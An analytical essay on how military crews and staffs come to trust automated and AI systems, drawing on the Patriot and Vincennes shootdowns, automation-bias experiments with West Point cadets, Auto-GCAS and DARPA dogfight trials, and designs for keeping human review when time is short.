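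The board also noted that real targets had been rare. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The Army had designed its procedures for heavy missile attacks, in which most alarms would have been true.

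Researchers often describe these shootings as automation bias, which generally fits the confirmed attacks but is a little unfair to the crew that shot down the Tornado. They had no link to other units and no reply from the aircraft, so they had little contrary evidence to ignore and few ways to find more. Their trust was badly calibrated mainly because the Army had given them no way to judge how far to trust the system.

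### The Vincennes and Flight 655

The error aboard the *Vincennes* was almost the reverse. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Intelligence reports had suggested an attack that weekend, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*.

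The ship's Aegis combat system tracked an aircraft that was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. One sailor reported a military code associated with F-14s, and others called out that the aircraft was descending. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that it might be a threat.

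The Navy's inquiry concluded that the military code had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the sailor had left the IFF query pointed at the airfield. It attributed the rest mainly to crew members who, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. The display made this easier because the large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small one and work out for themselves whether it was rising.

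Aegis supplied a code and a series of altitudes, from which the crew had to conclude that the aircraft was a civilian one climbing after take-off. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as such, which slightly overstates what the system did. But the data were correct, and 290 people would probably have lived if the crew had acted on them.

CSET's study treats the case as an example of bias against automation, which is only partly right. The captain of the *Vincennes* relied on what his crew told him, and they had misread or misremembered the screen. Nobody appears to have read the correct altitude and decided that Aegis must be wrong. More faith in Aegis would have helped only if it had led someone to check the screen again.

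### What the Army and the Navy taught their crews

Patriot and Aegis have similar automation. In both, the crew can identify each track by hand or let the computer do it. Both can pick out threats and leave the firing to a person, or fire by themselves unless someone stops them. CSET's comparison is useful because the two services used this automation so differently.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the Patriot crews' habits to doctrine, training and reputation. The guidance favoured the automatic mode, and critics said that training consisted of rote drills that gave crews little practice in judgment. Crews also remembered the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, and they learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. That reputation was poorly founded, since in 1992 the US government's audit office found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per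 cent of Patriot engagements in that war.

The Navy gave people a larger role. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy told them that the IFF equipment may well be faulty and that they should get as many air units as possible to investigate the contact.

The same passage adds that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". So a crew can thoroughly distrust its equipment and still be quick to shoot. Distrusting a machine makes people safer only if they have something better to rely on, and a frightened crew with three minutes left may rely on its expectations.

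The comparison is limited evidence because the accidents happened fifteen years apart, in different kinds of fighting. The Navy manual dates from after the *Vincennes* shooting, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. A few accidents also cannot show which service made fewer mistakes overall. But they make it implausible that the machine's design alone determines how much people rely on it.

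### Experience with AI and bad advice

Experiments can measure reliance more directly than accident reports can. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. As a Pentagon official, Michael Horowitz also led the revision of Directive 3000.09.

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and made right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested. After receiving the advice, participants could change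 their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

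The curve is plausible, but it measures how often people followed advice, whether or not the advice was right. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has not shown bias. The experts' end of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. A separate analysis gives better evidence of good judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of accurate decisions about the AI's corrections rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

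For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0 per cent of the time.

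Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill in practice. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was not (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), and it made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a person. This is roughly how calibrated trust should look. The public showed no such sensitivity to testing.

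Cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 per cent of rounds, about as often as the public (45.1 per cent). These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion, because the analysis seems to count people as rejecting advice when they were already right and kept their answer after the AI agreed with them. It covers 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9).

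The researchers think West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they say they cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the cadets took it three years later. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, where guessing would get about 50 per cent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment allows for the difference in practice scores but may not fully remove its effect.

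The experiment also could not test errors of omission, because someone always gave advice before a participant could change an answer. It therefore provides no evidence about the guard who hears a motor and waits for the alarm. The cadets were also students with no experience of running a Patriot battery at night.

### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed more experienced people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges who were mostly between 36 and 55. They read descriptions of imaginary AI systems in a large war against an equal opponent. He randomly varied nine features of the systems, including purpose, precision, autonomy, expected casualties and regulation. The officers rated their trust in each system on a five-point scale, which he converted to run from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one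 changed the ratings.

Average trust was 0.59 for systems with moderate precision and 0.70 for those with the highest, a difference of slightly less than half a point on the original scale. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. They also trusted it more when a person kept some control and when international rules governed its use.

Most of these preferences are sensible, and they are evidence against the idea that officers defer to any machine. The effect of regulation is harder to interpret. International rules might make a system more reliable by forcing its makers to test it, or they might only reassure officers or spread the blame if something goes wrong, which would raise trust without making the system more trustworthy.

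Precision is also easier to judge in the survey than in a headquarters. The surveyed officers read how precise each system was, but an officer in a headquarters would be more likely to see an average accuracy score, which could be as misleading as the vehicle detector's.

### From surveys to behaviour under fire

Surveys can show which kinds of AI people will accept. Senior officers' acceptance matters because they help decide what the armed forces buy and how they use it, but people can accept a system without trusting it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support was lowest for fully autonomous lethal force. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country needed it against its rivals.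 Someone could favour buying an AI weapon for that reason and still distrust it enough to check every output.

Stated trust may also be a poor guide to what people do. The West Point cadets scored 0.61 on a scale of trust in AI and comparable members of the public scored 0.59, yet the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. In the combined sample, beliefs about AI did not significantly predict whether people followed its wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn found a link between trust and switching in their much larger sample, so attitudes probably have some influence. But a survey of a unit's attitudes would still be weak evidence that its members will notice a false alarm.

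Experiments with a time limit resemble combat more closely, but a participant who misidentifies an aircraft on a screen kills nobody and is in no danger. Fear could make a crew stick to the machine's answer or, as on the *Vincennes*, see what they already expected. None of these studies can show which is more likely. Researchers could get better evidence by testing serving crews in simulators, late in a long shift, with false tracks and faulty displays introduced without warning. They could record what each person looked at before firing, as well as how much they said they trusted the system.

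## How crews and staffs come to trust a system

A crew that has never fought with a new system still has to decide how far to trust it. They can go by test results, their own experience, the word of colleagues, what the display shows them and what they know of the system's limits. Any of these can mislead them. A US Air Force system that takes control of a fighter jet to stop it hitting the ground is a good case for studying all five. Pilots could switch the system off, and they initially "did not really like" it, as Air Force researcher Joseph Lyons recalled in Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust*.

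### A system designed to act late

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, locates the jet on a digital terrain map and compares its predicted path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

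Earlier systems only gave warnings, which were not enough. False warnings led pilots to turn the systems off, an unconscious pilot could not respond, and a disoriented one might respond wrongly (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*). A Pentagon safety council found in 2005–06 that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous warning systems.

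The designers of Auto-GCAS followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Not impeding the pilot ranks above avoiding collision because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would spoil their missions. They would switch it off and lose its protection.

The engineers therefore had to find out how late an automatic recovery had to begin for pilots to accept it. In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The tests showed that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground.

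Earlier designers had measured the safety margin in height, which works badly for aircraft that descend at very different rates. In 1.5 seconds, a jet descending at 20 metres per second loses 30 metres, and one diving at 150 metres per second loses 225. A system with a fixed margin of 225 metres would interrupt the gentle descent with more than 11 seconds to spare, while one with a fixed margin of 30 metres would have a fifth of a second to spare in the dive.

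### What convinced the pilots

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability, its display and its manoeuvre. The manoeuvre, a wings-level pull at five times the force of gravity, matched their training.

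According to Air Combat Command, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. A rule of thumb gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no failures have occurred. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is below 3 divided by the number of trials, here 3 ÷ 1,670, or about 0.18 per cent. This limit applies in service only if the pull-ups there resemble those in the tests.

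The Air Force Research Laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. This figure measures something different from the perfect test record, because a system can work every time it activates and still not cover every kind of crash. A pilot who remembered only the test record would trust the system slightly too much.

Experience builds trust more slowly. Niedober and colleagues found that engineers and test pilots started with what they called "healthy skepticism", which meant withholding trust until the data justified it. Their confidence grew as the system kept working.

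But a run of successes teaches people little about when a system will fail. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Elin Bahner and two colleagues had 24 participants use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had not. The experiment was small and did not involve combat, but it suggests that a crew should see a system fail before they depend on it.

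Colleagues' stories can persuade people to trust a system they have never felt act. Lyons and colleagues cite research in which social beliefs and organisational norms predicted early trust in a new technology. There were good stories to tell about Auto-GCAS, starting with an F-16 it saved over Syria. The latest count from the Air Force Research Laboratory, on an undated page, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014.

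These rescues are strong evidence that the system is worth having, but weaker evidence of how often it works, because pilots it fails to save cannot report the failure. To estimate how often it works, the Air Force would also have to count the crashes the system should have prevented and check whether the pilot in each had switched it off.

The display gives pilots evidence during the flight. Two arrows on it move towards each other as the jet nears the point of automatic recovery, and the test pilots said this helped them anticipate the recovery. The arrows do not show how uncertain the system's prediction is. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues with unmanned vehicles, information about uncertainty helped operators most in rejecting bad plans.

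Lyons and colleagues also saw a danger in the arrows, which show pilots exactly how much lower they can fly. A pilot who believed that Auto-GCAS would always activate might fly more aggressively and treat the system as a combat tool. The designers had assumed that pilots would not change how they flew.

Clear limits probably made Auto-GCAS easier to accept. Niedober and colleagues asked engineers how much automation they would be comfortable with, using Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Eighty per cent chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then informs the person. Earlier, 65 per cent of pilots had given the same answer. Level 7 gives a machine a lot of authority, but Auto-GCAS takes control only to avoid the ground and only for a few seconds.

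These studies are also limited because they rely on small groups of people who tested or built the system, and because some of the researchers worked for organisations that had helped develop it. Frontline pilots might weigh the same evidence differently.

### Measuring trust in a dogfight

Interviews record what pilots say about their trust, often long after the flight. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tried to measure that trust in the air. According to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019), the programme was based on the idea that pilots would soon fly alongside capable drones and act more like team captains, so they would have to leave some of the dogfighting to AI.

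Researchers at the University of Iowa used a two-seat L-29 training jet to measure pilots' trust in an AI. The AI generated control inputs, and a safety pilot carried them out, according to *Automating Flight Control*, an article on the trials. The pilot being studied watched the AI's flying while managing the rest of the mission.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. They recorded when pilots disengaged the AI, how much they looked across to check on it, and their mental workload, and compared these measures with traditional questionnaires. The method could track changes in trust during a fight, but the researchers left it to later work to determine whether a pilot trusted the AI too much, too little or about right.

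It is hard to judge from a pilot's behaviour whether they trust an AI too much, because the same behaviour can be sensible or reckless. A pilot who spends 10 per cent of the time checking on the AI is using attention efficiently if the AI is flying well, but is complacent if it is drifting towards the ground. Researchers would have to score the AI's flying at the same moments and see whether the pilot checked more when it flew badly.

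DARPA also considered a measure from self-driving cars, the distance travelled between disengagements. This number is hard to interpret by itself because it falls when the AI makes more mistakes or when pilots become more nervous. A better standard, from Halldale's article about one of the contractors, *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, is that the human should take control if the AI is doing something it shouldn't. To apply it, someone has to judge whether each takeover was warranted and identify the moments when the pilot should have taken over but did not.

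In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the AI and their other tasks. With the system, pilots performed better, had a lower mental workload and trusted the AI more. The better performance is the most reassuring result. More trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before.

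The programme later moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI can fly directly. In 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI, but DARPA reported that they never needed to. In 2026 test pilots used AI aboard an experimental jet to evade a simulated missile, according to AIAA (2026), the American aerospace institute. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells flights in military jets, identifies the aircraft as the X-62A and says both pilots kept their hands clear of the stick.

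The pilots kept their hands off the stick, which shows they were willing to let the AI fly. But there was apparently nothing to correct, so we can't tell from this whether they would have noticed a mistake in time. A harder test would have the AI misbehave without warning, at a safe height, and measure how long the safety pilot took to step in.

### Can trust form in 30 days?

DARPA counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to the X-62A's flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Test crews could keep up because it was their job to learn about each version and they had engineers beside them. A staff officer who uses a language model to summarise intelligence has neither advantage.

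In the January 2026 strategy, the Department of War told its chief AI office to arrange a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Suppliers must therefore be able to deliver a new model within a month, but the strategy does not order every unit to give up its old one. Units are still likely to feel pressure to switch, because the same passage says the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old".

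Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the 30 days with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud. During those 18 months, officers went without a better model, but testers had time to learn how it failed.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model if nobody has mapped its failures, and then they stop using it. They also warn that fluent, precise recommendations encourage people to defer to a model too much. Both could happen in the same headquarters if staff accept every recommendation at first and abandon the model after an embarrassing mistake.

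To show how unreliable language models can be, Kane and Chaudhry write that frontier models, the most advanced of their time, hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual queries. They add that these models invent answers about things that do not exist up to 94 per cent of the time. A hallucination here is an answer that the model's training data or the text in front of it does not support. The numbers do come from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), but Kane and Chaudhry describe them in a way that is misleading in three respects.

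The worst scores, 85 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and 94 per cent for Mistral 7B, came from small, freely available models that were behind the frontier even when the researchers tested them. All 13 models in the main tests are old by 2026 standards. The range from 27 to 85 per cent covers only the questions a model answered. Llama 3.1 405B, which had the lowest rate, declined 57 per cent of the questions, so it answered only about 12 per cent of all the questions wrongly (0.43 × 0.27).

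Kane and Chaudhry's broader point that reliability depends heavily on the task holds up well. This table gives error rates for two of the larger models. The figures for summaries come from a separate public leaderboard that Bang and colleagues report.

| Task and type of error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions: wrong, among those answered | 45% | 27% |
| Invented species and medicines: treated as real | 66% | 11% |
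| Invented businesses, events and products: treated as real | 19% | 2% |
| Summaries of a supplied text: inconsistent with the text | 1.5% | 3.9% |

An officer could reasonably have trusted either model to summarise a report, but not to recall from memory which unit was based at an airfield. Neither model was better at everything. Intelligence staff work every day with documents that contradict one another or do not contain the answer. Bang and colleagues also describe tests in which models given such documents often answered confidently anyway.

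Habits learned on one version of a system can also become dangerous with the next. Llama 3.3 70B answered 40 per cent of the factual questions correctly, against 30 per cent for its predecessor of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B. This was partly because the new model declined far fewer questions. Among the questions each model did answer, the share of wrong answers rose from 37 to 50 per cent. Someone who had learned that the old model usually declined questions it could not answer correctly would have trusted the new one too much.

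A month is too short to learn such things by experience alone. Suppose an officer carefully checks ten answers on each of 20 working days, and the model makes a particular serious mistake once in every 500 answers. The chance that the officer never sees the mistake in those 200 answers is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent. If 50 officers each checked that many answers and recorded the mistakes in a shared log, they could expect about 20 examples in the same month.

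Wood, who compares the users of opaque AI to dog handlers, thinks people need to be "intimately and habitually teamed" with the systems they oversee. That habit is hard to form with a model that may be replaced in a few weeks. Staff could still learn to trust a process, such as testing every new model with a fixed set of questions from their own work. This would reveal a large drop in accuracy on those questions, but not a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. Some justified trust can therefore form within 30 days, but it would rest mostly on other people's tests and records. Staff would develop a handler's familiarity with the system only later, if at all.

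### What training teaches

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI. It calls for training personnel who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limitations well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. Armed forces do this in different ways, and there is little public evidence of what works.

The best-documented training is at West Point. Kahn and colleagues report that all its cadets, including those who study English or politics, learn about military technology and responsible use. The academy also teaches them all core skills in working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". For people already in service, the Pentagon offers free training in GenAI.mil, its platform for giving about three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models. When it launched the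 platform in December 2025, it described the training as a way to build confidence in using AI.

Cadets' attitudes seem to reflect teaching about AI's limits as well as its benefits. They were more enthusiastic than comparable members of the public about AI's useful applications, but also more worried about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while among the public the share who agreed was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed.

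The cadets' results in the aircraft-identification task are weak evidence of how training affects reliance, because Kahn and colleagues did not test the cadets before their courses and the academy selects its students. If training did help, it made cadets less likely to follow wrong advice but no more likely to accept correct advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice may need different remedies. A stronger study would randomly assign cadets to take an AI course this year or next, and test both groups after the first finishes the course and before the second starts it.

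Course records are a poor substitute for such tests. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes rating how ready people are to use a system, as well as how ready the technology is. The evidence it lists ranges from course completion rates to simulator certification, which requires operators to respond correctly in AI-assisted scenarios. Simulators are more expensive, but only they show whether someone can catch a wrong recommendation. If models change every few months, a certificate would also need an expiry date, or at least the name of the version it covers.

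### Willingness to use or knowing when to refuse

When armed forces say they want their people to trust AI, they may want them to be willing to adopt a system, or to be able to tell when to refuse its output. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes the second as the aim of human factors research, which seeks appropriate reliance rather than trust for its own sake. Lyons and colleagues lean towards the first when they warn designers about ending up with a "distrustful user base".

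Crews have the most reason to adopt a system when it is well tested and nobody could do better at the moment it acts. A pilot who has passed out cannot judge whether Auto-GCAS is right to pull up, so the pilot must decide beforehand whether to leave it switched on. Its test results and the rescues it has made are both good reasons to do so. Even a less proven system needs some willing users, because people who refuse to try it never learn where it works well.

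A targeting officer's position is different because each recommendation calls for a separate decision. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. One staff accepts all 100. Another accepts 85 of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. The second staff uses the software less and loses five valid targets, but it prevents eight mistaken strikes. Its approach is better unless a mistaken strike is less than five-eighths as bad as a missed target, and few commanders would say that of a mistaken strike on a school.

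Supporters of adoption could answer that real staffs may reject good recommendations. If a staff rejected 40 good recommendations to stop one bad one, its caution would do serious harm, and in a fast battle some of the targets it passed up would fire on friendly forces. This is a good reason to measure wrong refusals as carefully as wrong acceptances, but not to reward acceptance itself.

The January strategy makes that a practical question, because it ties future funding mainly to how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. The software can record use automatically. To measure good judgment, a headquarters has to find out afterwards which recommendations were right, including the ones its officers refused. In war, it may never learn whether a recommendation to strike was right if nobody struck the target.

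## Ways to keep control when time is short

A headquarters that cannot check every recommendation thoroughly must choose how long to spend on each one. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what that choice depends on.

Suppose each minute of delay costs L. A recommendation is wrong with probability p, and acting on a wrong one costs C. An officer who checks for t minutes catches a share 1 − exp(−t/T) of the errors, where T describes how slow the checking is. With T at 5 minutes, five minutes of checking catches 63 per cent of errors and ten minutes catches 86 per cent. The expected cost of delay and missed errors together is:

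L × t + p × C × exp(−t/T)

Every extra minute costs the same but catches fewer errors than the minute before. The officer should stop when another minute would cost as much as it saves, which gives:

best review time = T × ln(pC ÷ (LT))

If pC is at most LT, even the first seconds of checking cost more than they save, and the best review time is zero.

Let T be 5 minutes, p 0.1 and C 1,000. If each minute of delay does 1 unit of harm, as it might before a planned strike, the best review time is 5 × ln(20), or about 15, minutes. A review of that length catches 95 per cent of errors and cuts the expected total harm from 100 units to 20. If each minute of delay does 100 units of harm, as it might under missile attack, the best review time is zero. Review stops being worthwhile once delay does 20 units of harm per minute. Doubling C would lengthen the 15-minute review by only about 3.5 minutes,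 because that review already catches most errors.

The formula assumes that each minute of delay does the same harm, but for a ship under attack, delay does almost no harm until the deadline and may lose the whole ship after it. The formula also assumes that the officer knows p and C and never rejects a good recommendation. The least realistic assumption is that enough checking will catch any error. If the officer can consult only the database the software used, perhaps only 30 per cent of errors can be detected. The best review then lasts nine minutes and misses 75 per cent of errors. The review is shorter because further checking would be useless, and the officer needs a second source more than extra time.

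The model is also open to a legal objection. It weighs delay against civilian deaths, whereas the law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A commander may not skip those precautions just because delay has become more harmful. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and a crew with 11 seconds can do less than a staff with a week. But a staff that had a week and spent it on other targets could not use the model's result to justify skipping precautions.

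This objection rules out using the formula to decide whether to check at all. The formula can still help divide the time left once the legal minimum is met. If it gives zero for a strike that could kill civilians, the commander may have to hold fire or change the plan until a check is possible. An army can also change the quantities in the formula by making errors rarer or less harmful, making checks faster, or planning so that delay does little harm.

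### Limits set in advance

A commander can make some decisions before time runs short by restricting what an autonomous weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These limits matter because, as A News points out, the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

All four limits appear in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Under the draft, states should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the mission. Someone must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it must deactivate or destroy itself. A weapon with these limits still counts as autonomous, because the draft covers any weapon that finds and attacks targets unaided, even if a person set the target parameters.

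Limits on area and time reduce the number of harmless things a weapon can encounter. Suppose a vehicle that the software would mistake for a tank appears in each square kilometre once every 50 hours. A drone that searches a square five kilometres wide for forty minutes will encounter one on about every third mission (25 × 0.67 ÷ 50 = 0.33). If the commander limits the search to a square two kilometres wide for fifteen minutes, the drone will encounter one on about every fiftieth mission (4 × 0.25 ÷ 50 = 0.02). A cap of two attacks would stop faulty software from repeating a mistake more than once, though it would not make the first mistake less likely.

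The case for limits rests more on this kind of arithmetic than on trials, but limits do have diplomatic support. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the expert group called for limits on targets, duration and scope in 2023. The group's chair reported that it adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of a preparatory meeting. At that meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, so the December 2025 wording may not match the final text.

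States also disagree about how much control limits set in advance can provide. In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asks them whether people can exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control". Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. A government could therefore accept the text and treat limits set in the morning as sufficient control over an attack that evening.

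By evening those limits may be based on outdated information. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus was a lawful target when the commander set the limits but is a protected object by the time the weapon arrives. If a target's use has a 2 per cent chance of changing each hour, the chance that it has changed within twelve hours is about 22 per cent (1 − 0.98¹²).

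The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. It says earlier drafts contained this restriction. The proposal deals well with changes of use, because a tank is much less likely than a bus to become civilian between launch and impact. It helps less with recognition errors, because software that mistakes a crop sprayer for a tank would treat it as a permitted target. It also does not protect a family sheltering beside a real tank, so limits on place and time are still necessary.

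### Approval for grave or doubtful cases

Limits reduce the number of decisions that people must make during an operation, but some remain. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, the Cipher Brief opinion piece in favour of thinner review, argues that reviewers who redo the software's work use up the time it saved, but may add little if they don't. The piece favours treating reversible and irreversible actions differently. It also argues that where people no longer really review decisions, armed forces should slow the system down, narrow its job, or admit that the decision is effectively autonomous and design the controls accordingly.

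Tiered review is one way to keep control when time is short. People must approve grave or doubtful cases, and the system proceeds with the rest unless someone vetoes them. Suppose an officer has an hour to review 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong. With T at 5 minutes, an officer who spends 36 seconds on each would catch about one error. If the system flags 20 recommendations that contain eight of the errors, and the officer spends three minutes on each of those, the officer would catch between three and four. But if the flags are no better than chance, those 20 would contain about two errors, and the officer would catch fewer than one, which is slightly worse than having no flags.

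Most designs flag some cases based on the software's own confidence. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose setting confidence thresholds and automatically sending ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review. They are stricter than most supporters of tiers because they would never let a model's output trigger force directly. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no test of the design.

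Confidence scores can be wrong in the cases where they matter most. The classifier gave the crop sprayer a score of 0.91, so a threshold of 0.90 would have put it among the cases that need no approval. A score measures how well an input fits the patterns the software has learned, so it may be high for a good decoy. A program that relies on an outdated database can also give a very high score to a building that became a school years ago.

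Safer flags depend on facts from outside the model, such as the distance to the nearest homes, the age of the target record, or whether anyone has looked at the site recently. The Cove suggests flagging a recommendation when its data come from an unknown or allied source, or when the model has recently changed. In its scheme, however, a flag changes the paperwork and the later review but does not stop the strike. Commanders could also send a random sample of unflagged cases to full review to learn what kinds of error the flags miss.

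The Cove suggests requiring a second person to approve a strike in the gravest cases. Each unit would set the threshold, for example by expected civilian harm, as well as the second person's rank and the longest delay allowed. Setting the delay beforehand is sensible, but the unit must also decide what happens when it runs out. If the strike then goes ahead, it no longer needs the second person's approval, and that person can only stop it by objecting in time.

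A second signature also adds little if the second person cannot judge the work. The Cipher Brief cites a Microsoft programme that ProPublica exposed in 2025. Engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems, and American "digital escorts" entered the changes for them. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were approving.

### When the veto window shrinks

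The veto tier is only useful if whoever sets the waiting time gives the operator long enough to decide. In the earlier drone and barn example, the operator needed 14 seconds to decide to abort, so a 30-second window is long enough, with some time to spare. If a commander under attack cuts the window to 10 seconds, the veto button still works, but the operator can't decide in time to use it.

The same can happen without anyone changing the setting. If three drones propose targets at once and the operator takes 14 seconds to check each target, the third check ends after 42 seconds, 12 seconds after its 30-second window has closed. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* reports that cheap drones and AI target identification have cut the time from detection to strike from days to minutes, and that this strains what a person can perceive and authorise.

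People may also adapt in ways that defeat the design. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that decision-makers in future wars will relieve bottlenecks by bundling decisions. An operator who approves ten proposals with one click has kept up with the queue but judged none of them separately. The 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described to +972 Magazine make this prediction plausible.

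A designer can protect the time an operator has to review each attack. The system could wait to start a new countdown until the operator has dealt with the last one, and go back to requiring approval whenever the queue grows too long. Some targets would escape under these rules, but without them, the number of unchecked attacks rises when the operator is busiest.

### The officer's judgment before the machine's

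Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states should reduce automation bias as much as possible, but the draft doesn't specify how. One option is to hide the software's recommendation until the officer has studied the images and reports and recorded a judgment. If the two differ, the case is reviewed again.

Suppose officers answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85 per cent of the time and the software 90 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 22 per cent of cases, and the headquarters can spend its time on those. Both will be wrong in only 1.5 per cent of cases (0.15 × 0.10). If officers instead saw the software's answer first and always agreed with it, they would be wrong in 10 per cent of cases. The benefit disappears if both judgments come from the same outdated record, because the officer and the software would then be wrong together.

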